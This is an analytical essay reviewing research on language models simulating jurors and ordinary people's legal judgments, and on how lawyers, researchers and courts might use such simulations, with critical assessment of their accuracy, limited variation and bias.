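Interviews give the model much more information about a person than a list of traits does. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each. To simulate each person, the researchers put the interview transcript in the prompt and had the model answer as that person. On a long social survey, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their own answers, a simulation that matches 68% of them scores 85%. This is an impressive result for predicting individuals, and Thomson Reuters'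 *Synthetic Surveys as Early Stage Analytical Tools for Survey Work in Litigation* (2026) presents it to lawyers as a sign of the potential of simulated surveys for exploratory work. But the researchers tested survey answers, personality scales, economic games and psychology experiments, not verdicts. A lawyer also can't interview a prospective juror for two hours. The method would suit a standing panel of volunteers from one district, whose interviews a researcher could reuse for many cases.

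The remaining method is to train the model on human answers, which changes the model itself instead of the prompt. The largest example is Centaur, the version of Llama 3.1 whose answers failed to reflect many of the changes in Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios. Its training data contained ten million answers from more than 60,000 people, and it predicted the choices of new participants in those experiments better than the original Llama did. Many of the experiments involved gambling, learning or memory, which may be why the training did not help with moral scenarios. A few thousand answers about trials may be more useful for simulating jurors.

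### Probably guilty, but not convicted

Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, used plain instruction. They gave GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the materials from a mock-jury experiment by Fraser and colleagues (2023), an eight-page transcript of a sexual-assault trial with opening and closing statements, testimony and jury instructions. Its 24 versions vary the defendant's race (Black or White) and occupation (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five), and the years that passed before the report (5, 20 or 35). Each model judged each version 32 times in separate conversations, giving a probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and a verdict each time, for a total of 2,304 responses.

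The models rated guilt as more likely than people did, with a mean of 63.56 against 58.82. Yet they convicted in 21% of their responses, compared with 49% for people.

These figures are compatible if the models convicted only at a higher probability of guilt than people did. Suppose that each juror convicts when their estimate of that probability passes some threshold, and that the estimates follow a bell curve. People convicted about half the time, so their threshold must have been close to their mean estimate of about 60. The models convicted about a fifth of the time, so their threshold must have been above about four-fifths of their estimates, or a little over 70. With people's threshold, the models would have convicted in roughly two-thirds of their responses.

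The spread of the answers also affects verdicts, because when opinions vary widely, some jurors will pass even a high threshold for conviction. Standard deviations for people ranged from 22 to 32 points across the versions of the case, compared with 11.8 for o1-preview, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 2.7 for Claude. About three in ten of the human participants would have convicted at a threshold of 72, whereas nearly all of Claude's answers, which clustered around 62, fell below it. Sun and colleagues report that verdicts did not differ significantly between models, but their regression tables put Claude's odds of convicting at only 1% or 2% of o1-preview's. Since the overall conviction rate was 21%, Claude must have convicted almost nobody, and the other two models must have convicted in about 31% of their responses.

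The researchers suggest that the models were applying a standard closer to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and some responses included the point that a not guilty verdict does not mean the defendant is innocent. This may be a virtue in a juror, but it makes the models' verdicts bad predictions of the public's. A researcher could discard those verdicts and apply people's threshold for conviction to the models' probabilities of guilt. That would improve the average, but Claude would go from convicting almost nobody to convicting in more than 80% of its responses, because its probabilities are so close together that a small shift in the threshold changes most of its verdicts.

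The table shows how each detail of the case changed the models' verdicts. The odds of conviction are the number of convictions divided by the number of acquittals. An odds ratio of 2 means that the detail doubles those odds.

| Change to the case | Effect on people's verdicts | Odds ratio for the models (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| White defendant instead of Black | More convictions | 1.58 (1.29 to 1.93) |
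| Dentist instead of landscaper | No robust effect | 1.25 (1.02 to 1.53) |
| Five accusers instead of one | More convictions | 18.16 (12.92 to 25.93) |
| Report after 5 years instead of 35 | No robust effect | 1.60 (1.25 to 2.05) |

Given an overall conviction rate of 21%, the odds ratio for the number of accusers implies that the models convicted in about 3% of responses with one accuser and about 39% with five. The models reproduced both effects that Fraser and colleagues had found in people. They also showed two effects that had not been clear in people, so a lawyer who relied on the models would worry too much about a 35-year delay.

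Before giving a verdict, each model answered nine other questions, such as how typical a sex offender the defendant seemed and how strong the accuser's memory was likely to be. The answers suggest that delay mattered partly because the models expected old memories to be weak. But the more a model agreed that trauma strengthens memory, the more a long delay lowered its estimate of guilt, which is the opposite of what that belief should imply. These answers correlate with the verdict but may not explain it. One question was about how worried the model was about appearing racist, and being asked this could affect how the model treats race. But the main results don't depend on these questions. In an earlier pilot without them, GPT-4o and Claude also treated White defendants more harshly, though the difference was smaller than it was for people, and convicted more often after a short delay.

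The researchers also showed the models two transcripts at once and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. o1-preview consistently chose the landscaper over the dentist, although the dentist had fared worse when the models read one transcript at a time. As with the bath story, the result from showing one version at a time is more relevant to predicting verdicts.

### Matching models to 1,200 mock jurors

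After their trouble with invented jurors, Harrington and Stillwell recruited about 1,200 Americans who were eligible for federal jury service. The participants imagined a joint trial of George and William for armed robbery, at which the prosecution introduces a statement that George made to the police. Each participant read one of four versions of the statement:

- George says that he and William committed the robbery.
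- George says that he and "the other person" committed it.
- George says that he and "[blank]" committed it.
- George says that he and a man called John discussed killing the victims on the drive to the scene. William later testifies that he was in the car but couldn't hear them over the radio.

Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how much more likely the statement made them to find William guilty. The versions of the statement come from Supreme Court cases about whether a jury may hear one defendant's confession when it implicates another defendant who cannot cross-examine him. Part of the legal question is whether jurors can still work out whose name was hidden.

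The researchers then gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each participant's sex, ethnicity, party, income and education, and asked for the rating such a juror would give. They left out age, although they had used it to make the sample representative. The table shows each model's mean absolute error, with the signed error in brackets. A positive signed error means the model rated the statement as more incriminating than people did. The column for people shows how far their ratings were, on average, from the human mean.

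| Mock jurors | Number | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,198 | 2.03 | 2.52 (−0.04) | 2.93 (+0.81) | 3.36 (−2.34) |
| Women | 600 | 2.15 | 2.61 (+0.18) | 3.00 (+0.98) | 3.29 (−2.16) |
| Men | 584 | 1.89 | 2.44 (−0.25) | 2.86 (+0.65) | 3.45 (−2.51) |
| White | 705 | 2.03 | 2.53 (−0.05) | 2.87 (+0.73) | 3.37 (−2.36) |
| Black | 178 | 1.98 | 2.56 (−0.35) | 2.97 (+0.82) | 3.43 (−2.44) |
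| Asian | 124 | 1.97 | 2.44 (−0.36) | 2.99 (+0.44) | 3.59 (−2.57) |
| Hispanic or Latino | 113 | 2.08 | 2.65 (+0.47) | 3.28 (+1.21) | 3.13 (−1.96) |
| Democrat | 401 | 1.97 | 2.52 (+0.18) | 2.92 (+1.12) | 3.29 (−2.20) |
| Independent | 420 | 2.07 | 2.65 (−0.30) | 2.97 (+0.67) | 3.40 (−2.43) |
| Republican | 377 | 2.02 | 2.37 (0.00) | 2.91 (+0.63) | 3.40 (−2.38) |
| Income below $25,000 | 138 | 1.89 | 2.54 (−0.25) | 2.73 (+0.79) | 3.69 (−2.36) |
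| Income of $100,000 or more | 373 | 2.07 | 2.53 (+0.08) | 3.15 (+0.75) | 3.34 (−2.24) |
| High-school diploma | 158 | 1.88 | 2.60 (+0.06) | 2.90 (+1.15) | 3.49 (−2.49) |
| Graduate degree | 235 | 1.99 | 2.70 (+0.31) | 3.16 (+0.92) | 3.10 (−1.77) |

Always guessing the human mean would have given an error of 2.03, lower than that of any of the three models. The main text calls this mean "the group mean", but a footnote calls it the mean of all participants, so it is unclear whether the baseline used one guess for each group or the same guess for all 1,198 predictions. Either way, the models' use of five personal details did not make up for their other errors. Guessing the median would have done at least as well as guessing the mean, because no fixed guess has a lower mean absolute error than the median.

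This comparison is fair for predicting individuals but too strict for simulating a jury pool. A simulated pool could have exactly the right mix of high and low ratings but assign them to the wrong people at random. Its average error would then be the average distance between two randomly chosen people. For ratings on a bell curve, that is √2 times their average distance from the mean, or 2.87 points here, which is larger than GPT-4.1's error and nearly as large as Gemini's. A lawyer who wants to know how opinion will divide should compare the whole distributions instead.

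The errors varied much more between models than between groups of jurors. Harrington and Stillwell write that some platforms did worse at simulating jurors who were poorer, less educated or from ethnic minorities. Claude's error was larger for jurors with the lowest incomes than for those with the highest, and larger for those with a high-school diploma than for those with a graduate degree. Gemini's error was smaller for the lowest-income and less educated groups, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed with income. Claude underrated the evidence less when simulating Hispanic jurors than when simulating White ones.

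Claude's accuracy depended far more on what George said than on who the juror was. When George named William or the jury had to infer William's presence from the testimony, Claude's average ratings for each education level were between 5.25 and 5.87, close to people's averages of 5.20 to 6.06. When the statement said "the other person" or had a blank, people's averages were between 5.82 and 6.79, but Claude's were all below 2. Claude typically explained that the statement did not identify William. People apparently concluded that if two men are on trial for a robbery and one admits to having had a partner, the other man is probably the partner. The point in dispute is whether jurors work out whom a blank refers to, and a judge who relied on Claude to predict this would have got the wrong answer.

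The researchers suspect that hidden instructions and training for caution made Claude underrate the evidence, though they did not test this. General caution would not easily explain why Claude's ratings were about right for two of the statements but more than four points too low for the others. The ratings fit better with the idea that Claude reads a statement as a lawyer would and gives it no weight against anyone the statement doesn't identify.

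GPT-4.1 had a different problem, giving identical answers for whole groups of jurors. When George named William, it returned a 9 for all 46 Black jurors, all 33 jurors with only a high-school diploma and all 64 with incomes between $50,000 and $74,999, among other groups. Variance compression is a simpler explanation for this than Harrington and Stillwell's, which is that the model treated identity as a rule that determined the answer. The groups have little in common, and a model that answers 9 for nearly everyone will produce many groups in which everyone gets a 9.

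### Training on the jurors' answers

Harrington and Stillwell then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on their participants' responses, pairing each question with the mean or most common human answer. They report that the trained model's ratings were much closer to people's. On several questions, its answers were statistically consistent with the human distribution. For some demographic groups, the error fell from 40% to less than 10%.

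These results are less encouraging than they look, because no data were set aside for testing. The model was trained on what people say about these four statements and then tested on the same four, a test that a table of the human averages would also pass. Training on averages also teaches a model to give average answers, so it is likely to suppress the disagreement that a simulated jury needs. The article mentions an average error of 0.31 points. This must be the distance from group averages, since individual participants were themselves about two points from the mean, so it can't be compared with the 2.52 for GPT-4.1.

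A better test would be to train the model on three of the statements and have it predict the ratings for the fourth. The researchers plan to collect more than 5,000 responses and keep some for validation, but they intend to use the same four statements. That would show whether the model can predict new people's reactions to familiar evidence, but a trial lawyer usually needs to predict reactions to new evidence.

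### Defendants' statements and jurors' politics

JuryBench, a collection of 500 invented criminal cases, covers a much wider range of evidence and newer models. Cho-Ying Wu (2026) used it in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* to study whether defendants help themselves by addressing the jury. Each case has two possible defendants, one who fits a stereotype and one who goes against it, and each has a statement of about 15 sentences. Twelve simulated jurors, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, judge each defendant with and without the statement. They either acquit or choose from a list of charges, and a score from 0 (not guilty) to 15 records how serious the charge is.

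With 20 models, 12 jurors and four combinations of defendant and statement per case, 500 cases should produce 480,000 decisions. Wu reports 432,000, the number 18 models would produce, although the results list 20. Some decisions may be missing, but the discrepancy is unlikely to affect the broad findings.

The effect of a statement is

effect = severity without the statement − severity with it,

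so a positive number means that speaking helped the defendant. The average effect was negative for 15 of the 20 models. It ranged from +0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.59 for Qwen3, which is small on a 15-point scale. Depending on the model, between 68% and 86% of decisions did not change at all. Some of the changes may have been random, since a model can choose a different charge when it sees the same case twice.

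The written reasons suggest how speaking could hurt a defendant. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission, and others thought an emotional statement was inconsistent with the evidence. In a case where speaking appeared to help, a juror simulated by Gemini 3 Flash acquitted a woman accused of concealing a murder weapon after she explained that she had feared retaliation against her family.

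In a small human comparison, twelve people without legal training judged 25 of the cases before and after reading the statement. The statement's average effect on their judgments was −0.29, and 70% of their decisions stayed the same. On the same cases, the effect was also negative for 16 of the 20 models, but averages across all 20 ranged from +0.50 to −0.92. Most models therefore matched the human result that speaking tends to backfire, but a lawyer who used only one could have received a much more or less favorable estimate than the human average. That average is also imprecise because it comes from only twelve people.

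Wu next examined which statements helped. A lawyer rated each statement for emotional force and remorse. The study measured how well the defendant's background fit the juror by multiplying two scores, each from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal), for the juror's ideology and the ideology of jurors likely to sympathise with the defendant. For a defendant at −3, a juror at −4 gives a fit of +12 and a juror at +4 gives −12. For most models, statements helped significantly more when the fit was better, and no model showed a significant opposite effect. Emotional force and remorse had less consistent effects. Remorse reduced severity for some models, increased it for others, including Grok 4.3, and made no clear difference for about half.

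Ideology also affected the choice of charge directly. Simulated conservatives chose the most serious charges, followed by simulated moderates and then simulated liberals. About 70% of the models also changed their decisions more after a statement when simulating conservatives.

These patterns agree with some published research on real and mock jurors, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the defendants' statements and the juror profiles, and was also one of the models that judged the cases. The prompt for the defendants asked for backgrounds that matched common prejudices, and the prompt for the jurors asked for some to seem more prejudiced than others. The verdict instructions told each model that its background might affect its decision. Under these conditions, background and ideology were very likely to make a difference. A practising lawyer checked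 the cases and sent 67 back to be rewritten, and an expert trained in sociology corrected 51 of the sympathy scores. These checks make the material more believable, but they can't show that real jurors would react to it in the same way.

The human comparison is inconclusive because it could not test background or ideology. Nearly all twelve participants described themselves as close to the political centre, and they tended to overlook the defendant's background when reading. If that is typical, models may give background more weight than people do in the kind of written study that researchers use them to replace. In the human answers, emotional force was associated with a lighter charge and remorse with a heavier one. If these twelve people were representative, a lawyer who used a model that associates remorse with a lighter charge would give the client the wrong advice.

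### From twelve opinions to one verdict

Predicting a jury's verdict requires more than predicting individual votes. If 49% of people would convict, as in Fraser and colleagues' study, the chance that twelve people chosen at random all agree before any discussion is about 1 in 2,000, so deliberation has to produce the agreement. Twelve copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, would nearly always agree to acquit from the start.

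The closest comparisons between simulated and real group discussion use puzzles and opinions instead of trials. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) recreated 100 recorded group discussions of the Wason card task. In the usual form of this puzzle, people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number. Shao simulated each participant with a DeepSeek model that started from the person's initial answer, then let the simulated participants talk to each other.

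How often the human groups reached full agreement depends on how one counts the roughly one-fifth of participants who never posted a message. Counting their last recorded choice gives full agreement in 24% of groups, while leaving them out gives 57%. The fairest comparison is with the 45 groups in which everyone posted. Of these, 51.1% reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% of their simulated counterparts in the model's ordinary mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. The gap is too large for the counting method to explain, and it remained when Shao let every discussion run to a fixed length instead of stopping once everyone agreed.

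The two modes seem to have reached agreement in different ways. In the ordinary mode, agreement fell from 87% to 31% when the simulated participants could not see one another's messages, so most of it depended on discussion. In the reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%, because copies of the same model reached the same answer separately even though they started from different people's beliefs.

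Agreement also didn't show that the answer was right. In the reasoning mode, 84% of the groups agreed on the correct cards in the classic puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", only 24.7% agreed on the correct cards and 74% agreed on wrong ones. A jury simulated this way could be unanimous because its members all misread the evidence in the same way.

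Simulated discussions of opinions also show too much agreement. *DEBATE* (2025) compares them with the discussions of 2,788 people in groups of four. Models without special training agreed with one another too quickly. Training on the human discussions brought the models' opinions closer to people's. Simulating an entire discussion was still harder than predicting the next step of a real one, presumably because each error becomes part of the conversation that follows.

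Using models from different developers avoids a discussion among copies of one model. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite discussed problems in a chat room in groups of three, with short messages and up to ten rounds. As in an earlier study with people, the answers improved during the discussion and stayed better when each model later answered alone. This similarity concerns the quality of the answers, and a group of models can improve as much as people do while still agreeing far more often.

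Simulated juries can also fail in the opposite direction, with jurors who rarely change their votes. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout play the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man accused of murder. Each simulated juror had the character's job, prejudices and manner of speaking, and in most runs the same initial vote. The discussion ended when all twelve agreed or when three ballots in a row brought no change. The jury failed to agree in 17 of 18 runs and acquitted in the other. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per run whatever the instructions. A reminder to keep an open mind raised the average number of changed votes per run for Llama 4 Scout from two to six.

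Ersoz attributes the difference to heavier training on human feedback in GPT-4o, but comparing two models with three runs per condition can't separate that effect from the models' other differences. The film is also a poor guide to real deliberation because its story is so unusual. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reported in *The American Jury* (1966) that the side with the majority on the first ballot won about nine times in ten. At that rate, a simulated jury that starts at 11 to 1 for conviction should usually convict, so neither the film's acquittal nor a long series of hung juries is realistic.

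The difference from Shao's results probably comes from the set-up. Shao's simulated participants began with an answer to a puzzle, which a good argument can overturn. The film's jurors began with a personality and often a vote, so staying in character can mean keeping the same position. A researcher could produce either a unanimous jury or a hung one by changing how firmly the prompt commits each juror to a position.

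A public demonstration at the University of North Carolina used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as jurors, without such characters, in a mock trial based on a real robbery case. UNC Hussman's *UNC Law holds mock AI jury* reports that they acquitted the defendant after nearly 13 minutes. ChatGPT had leaned towards guilty until it received the other two systems' responses. The real defendant was found guilty, but UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025) reports that a judge decided the case, so there is no jury verdict to compare.

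Until someone tests simulated deliberation against recorded mock juries, it may be safer to predict individual votes than to simulate the discussion. A researcher could correct the predicted votes with human data, then use what is known about real juries to estimate how a first ballot of, say, seven to five is likely to end. This method would miss the rare juries in which a single member wins over the rest, but no one has shown that simulated discussions can predict those juries either.

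## Using simulated lay judgments in legal work

How accurate a simulated juror needs to be depends on what people do with its answers. A lawyer who tries out two opening statements on simulated jurors will still face real ones and can adjust the argument if they look unconvinced. A defendant has no such protection if a judge relies on a simulation to decide what evidence the jury hears, or if simulated jurors decide the case.

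### Preparing a case

Before a trial, lawyers want to know which facts will trouble jurors, which arguments will persuade them and how much they might award. Lawyers who can afford it test the case on a human mock jury. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) cites an industry estimate that this costs between $10,000 and $60,000.

Several companies now sell simulated juries as a cheaper alternative. NisonCo's *AI-Powered Jury Simulator (JuryAI)* describes twelve jurors with backgrounds based on census data, who debate the case over several rounds. Legal Technology Hub, a software directory, lists SyntheticJuror as offering local juror profiles and predictions of emotional reactions. Jury Analyst uses its podcast, Science of Justice, to promote a simulator that it says draws on ten years of case data. Viewpoints advertises jurors who watch video, deliberate and answer a lawyer's questions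 about their votes. These product descriptions offer little evidence of accuracy.

Viewpoints has published one direct comparison with people, in *The Future of Litigation Research* (2026) by Byron Reeves, a Stanford professor, and Leo Yeykelis, the company's chief executive. At a lawyers' conference in Nashville, a human mock jury and 100 simulated jurors considered a fictional claim against a bar. The plaintiff had hurt her ankle on the bar's mechanical bull, and later broke her leg when a drunk customer from the same bar hit the vehicle she was riding in. The human jurors split 7 to 4 for the bar and would have awarded a little over $50,000 if forced to name a sum. The software combined its jurors into 10,000 juries, which most often split 7 to 5 for the bar, with an award of $200,000.

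Reeves and Yeykelis call this general agreement. But a vote of 7 out of 11 is consistent with about 35% to 85% of the public favouring the bar, and a coin toss would have picked the right side half the time. The difference between the awards matters more to a client deciding whether to settle. If the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning, her claim is worth about $20,000 based on the human jury's figure and $80,000 based on the simulation's.

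The 10,000 juries also add less information than 10,000 separately recruited juries would, because they are all combinations of the same 100 jurors. Sample results on the Viewpoints website show a defence majority on 57% of panels, a plaintiff majority on 23% and no majority on 20%, which the company calls the hung rate. Random draws of twelve from a pool in which 56.5% favour the defence would give almost exactly these figures, if "no majority" means a 6–6 split. The "hung rate" therefore appears to be the chance that the first vote is tied, not the chance that a jury fails to agree after deliberating.

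In another sample result, a new closing argument raises the defence's share from 57% to 66%. If these are also shares of panels, the increase requires only three or four of the 100 jurors to change sides, and that many might do so if the lawyer ran the same argument twice.

Independent evidence is less favourable. The law firm Holland & Hart quotes an analysis by Schweitzer and Salerno (2025), who compared commercial AI mock jurors on two cases. The predictions differed widely from people's decisions, from one another, and between runs of the same product. Two cases are still too few to settle the matter. A convincing test would follow Anthony (2025), who studied whether parallel juries, human panels that lawyers use during a live trial, predict the real jury's verdict. A vendor could record its predictions for dozens of trials before the verdicts. To support advice about arguments, it would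 also have to show that its simulated jurors usually prefer the same version of an argument as human mock jurors do.

Most errors hurt the client, through a bad settlement or a badly chosen argument. A large company can limit the damage by checking the simulation against a human mock jury. Arbel hopes that simulations will help people who can't afford a mock jury, such as a tenant in a dispute over repairs, but they are also the least likely to discover that a simulation is wrong.

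### Choosing jurors

Viewpoints also advertises profiles of favourable and unfavourable jurors "to guide your strikes", and the Nashville results included breakdowns by race and gender. American law limits how lawyers can use this information. A lawyer can challenge any number of prospective jurors for cause, but has to persuade the judge that each one can't be impartial. A prediction about people in their fifties doesn't show that a particular 54-year-old can't be impartial. Most courts also allow each side a limited number of peremptory challenges, or strikes, which normally need no explanation.

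In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race. Later decisions extended the rule to defence lawyers, to civil cases and to strikes based on sex. If the opposing side presents evidence that suggests discrimination, the lawyer who made the strike must give a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether it is genuine. In *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994), the Court rejected strikes based on generalisations about men and women, even where statistics might support them. A lawyer therefore could not strike women because a simulator predicted how women would vote, even if the prediction was correct.

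Leaving race and sex out of the software doesn't fully solve the problem. Momus Analytics, which scores real prospective jurors, told the *ABA Journal* (*AI tools can help litigators pick jurors*, 2023) that it ignores race, sex, religion, age and country of origin. But a person's neighbourhood or job can still stand in for race. In Washington State, a judge must refuse a strike if an objective observer could see race or ethnicity as a factor, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A lawyer who can't explain why a program gave someone a low score will struggle to answer an objection on this ground.

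Courts have generally allowed strikes based on occupation, so lawyers can still lawfully use some predictions. Those predictions still need to be accurate for individuals, and the models in Harrington and Stillwell's study were not. An error can lead a lawyer to strike a juror sympathetic to the client, and the excluded person loses the chance to serve.

### Designing research on juries

Researchers can use simulated jurors to find confusing wording, drop versions of a case that everyone would decide the same way, and choose which details to test on people. An experiment on negligence by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger shows how this might work. Ninety-nine people judged someone who had failed to take a precaution before an accident. On a 21-point scale, they rated the failure 4.98 points more negligent when 90% of people took the precaution than when 10% did. They rated it 1.11 points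 more negligent when the precaution was cheap enough to be worth taking than when it was not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Arbel repeated the experiment on seven models, each answering as 99 people with assigned backgrounds, and the effect of cost rose to 4.41 points. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal writing that cost should matter, or that people care about cost but Jaeger's study was too small to show it. A larger human study could help decide between these explanations, so the simulation has produced a useful research question.

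The simulation would be a poor guide to how many participants that study needs. If people's answers varied as much as they did for Jaeger, a researcher would need about 340 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.11-point effect. Someone who planned for 4.41 points would recruit about two dozen. A small human pilot would catch many errors of this kind, and the rest would cost the researcher money. False negatives do more lasting harm, because if a simulation wrongly suggests that a detail makes no difference, nobody may ever test it.

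Short surveys of people are already cheap. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, paid 500 people an average of $12.57 an hour for a survey that took under seven minutes. That is about $1.40 each, or $700 in total before the recruitment platform's fees. Simulation saves much more money on studies that would require participants to watch hours of filmed testimony, but researchers have tested it mostly on short written vignettes.

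### Telling a judge what a reasonable person would think

Judges often have to decide what a "reasonable person" would do or believe. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), a customer sued for a fighter jet that a television advertisement had jokingly offered in exchange for Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the claim because "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken the offer seriously. Arbel objects that the judge had no way to check this intuition about an advertisement aimed at teenagers.

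Arbel proposes that judges consult simulated people much as they consult a dictionary. A researcher would give each simulated person a background and a separate session, randomly assign versions of the question, and compare the answers. A judge could still depart from the result, but would have to defend the departure as a value judgment instead of presenting it as a fact about what people think. Arbel considers the method most suitable for factual questions, such as whether a label would mislead ordinary consumers, and least suitable for legal questions about what people ought to do. Where a legal standard combines both kinds of question, the method can inform only the factual part.

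The evidence comes from three published experiments that Arbel repeated on up to eight models. One was Jaeger's. Another, by Roseanna Sommers, concerned a customer who buys something only to earn reward points. A clerk lies to him about either what the product is or whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer but undermined his consent less.

| Judgment | People | Models with assigned backgrounds |
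|---|---|---|
| Negligence: effect of a common precaution (21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Negligence: effect of a cheap precaution (21-point scale) | +1.11 | +4.41 |
| Importance of the lie about the product (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Importance of the lie about points (1–7) | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| Consent after the lie about the product (1–7) | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after the lie about points (1–7) | 4.72 | 2.42 |

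The models predicted the direction of every effect correctly, including the odd combination in Sommers' study, which conflicts with the usual legal doctrine. Arbel concludes that they are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. Knowing what matters may be enough for a regulator choosing between two warning labels, but a judge often needs to know the level of the judgments as well. After the lie about points, people on average leaned towards saying that the customer had consented, while the models leaned strongly towards saying that he had not, so a judge who asked the models only whether ordinary people would see consent would get the wrong answer.

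In the third experiment, people rated a hidden fee in a contract. All eight models rated the fee highest on enforceability, lower on whether it had been agreed to, and lowest on fairness, the same order as people's ratings. But legally trained respondents had also given that order, so this doesn't show that the models match lay judgments in particular. Arbel's better test compared each model's ratings with those of both groups. Five of the eight models were closer to lay people, which could easily happen by chance.

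The models may also have reproduced the published results from their training data, because all three experiments had appeared in law reviews by 2021, years before the release of the models that Arbel tested. Arbel argues that a model could not have passed by reciting legal doctrine, but acknowledges that the models could have passed by repeating results from the articles.

Patel and colleagues tested 26 models on 25 questions about reasonable quantities, such as how many weeks a person should wait for a criminal trial. The models' answers usually fell within the human range but varied less than people's answers, and some models treated a flexible standard almost as a fixed rule. This reduced variation is a particular problem for rulings like the one in *Leonard*. A judge who rules that no reasonable person could take an advertisement seriously needs to know whether a sizeable minority did.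 If 20% of teenagers believed the offer but every simulated teenager took it as a joke, the simulation would support a dismissal that a survey might have prevented, and the customer would lose before a jury heard the case.

### A confession with the name removed

The redacted confession in Harrington and Stillwell's study poses the same problem in a criminal trial. William can't cross-examine his co-defendant, George, if George doesn't testify. Under *Bruton v. United States* (1968), a judge may not let the jury hear George's confession naming William, even with an instruction to consider it only against George. The Supreme Court later held that replacing the name with a blank was not enough (*Gray v. Maryland*, 1998), but it allowed "the other person" in *Samia v. United States* (2023). A judge considering new wording has to guess whether jurors will connect it to the defendant.

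Unlike the people in Harrington and Stillwell's survey, Claude Sonnet 4 gave little weight to a confession that hid William's name. A judge who relied on the model would probably admit such a confession, which would harm William. If a model instead exaggerated the connection between the confession and William, the prosecution might have to try the defendants separately or give up the evidence.

The survey costs more than prompting a model, but the difference shouldn't decide the matter. At the rate Patel and colleagues paid, 1,200 participants would cost about $1,700 before fees and the researcher's time. At the prices Arbel quotes for one OpenAI model, 1,200 prompts of 500 words, each with a 100-word answer, would cost about $16. Formal surveys can cost far more, and Arbel cites an old federal estimate of $65,000 each. But several courts could use the same survey of a common phrase, and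 an error in one criminal trial can put a person in prison for years.

The survey is also more accurate, because it measures the reaction that the model has to predict. With about 300 people per version, its sampling error is about 0.3 points either way, compared with Claude's error of more than four. A survey still has to resemble the case. "The other person" points clearly to William when two men are on trial, but much less clearly when there are six suspects. A model might help estimate the effects of such variations if researchers had first compared its predictions with people's answers on several of them. The study must also compare jurors who receive the judge's instruction with jurors who don't, because *Bruton* concerns whether people can put the confession out of their minds as well as whether they understand it.

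Lawyers can challenge a survey by questioning the expert about the sample and the wording, examining the individual answers or commissioning another survey. A simulation is easier to repeat with different wording, which helps an opponent test it but also lets a party try fifty prompts and present the most favourable result. Arbel suggests disclosing the model, the prompt and the backgrounds assigned to the simulated respondents, possibly under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, which lets a judge appoint an expert whom both sides can cross-examine. Disclosure helps only while the model remains available, and Harrington and Stillwell report that the versions they tested are no longer accessible through standard interfaces. None of these safeguards apply when a judge privately asks a chatbot.

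Even a perfect prediction of lay judgments would not settle the constitutional question in *Samia*. The majority relied on historical practice and on the presumption that jurors follow instructions. A survey could cast doubt on that presumption, but the Court would still have to decide how much doubt is constitutionally acceptable.

### Replacing jurors

Unlike the other uses, replacing a jury requires deciding whether the model should predict the jury's verdict or reach the correct one. Accurate prediction would mean reproducing real juries' mistakes and prejudices. A model meant to reach the correct verdict would need testing on cases where the truth is known, and those are rare.

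UNC School of Law's *Law School Students to Argue Before Jury of AI Programs* (2025) announced the October 2025 mock trial at the University of North Carolina as a way to start a discussion about accuracy, efficiency, bias and legitimacy. The trial was not a test of either kind. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed it, set it in 2036 under an imaginary law that replaces human jurors to reduce bias and mistakes. The defendant, Henry Justus, was a Black 17-year-old accused of helping to rob a white student by standing threateningly behind him.

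ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acquitted Justus because the evidence didn't prove that he shared the robber's intent. In the real case, which Kennedy had defended, a judge convicted and an appeals court upheld the conviction. The difference doesn't show who was right, because there is no independent record of what the real defendant intended. The AI jurors also received the live testimony as text, although much of the case depended on how someone stood and looked. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) reports that some of the systems called themselves undecided while giving confidence scores of about 0.55. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen argued afterwards that if these scores meant a 55% probability of guilt, the verdict should have been not guilty.

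One argument for AI jurors is that human jurors are flawed. Andy Hessick, the law school's interim dean, pointed out that they have biases, take mental shortcuts and stop paying attention. A model can process a very long trial without getting tired, and developers could try to make it treat similar defendants alike. Kennedy's argument, that AI trials would be faster, is stronger. Most American defendants plead guilty, so without a quick AI trial they may get no trial at all.

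Consistency is valuable only if the verdicts are good. A jury that misunderstands a redacted confession harms one defendant, but a model that misunderstands it would repeat the error in every court that used it. If someone noticed the error, developers could correct the model everywhere at once. *From Brainstorming to Juror*, a 2025 post on a law journal's blog, notes that lawyers can check an AI-written court filing for errors, while jury deliberations are hidden from view. A court could record simulated deliberations, but a model's written reasons do not reliably show how it reached its verdict.

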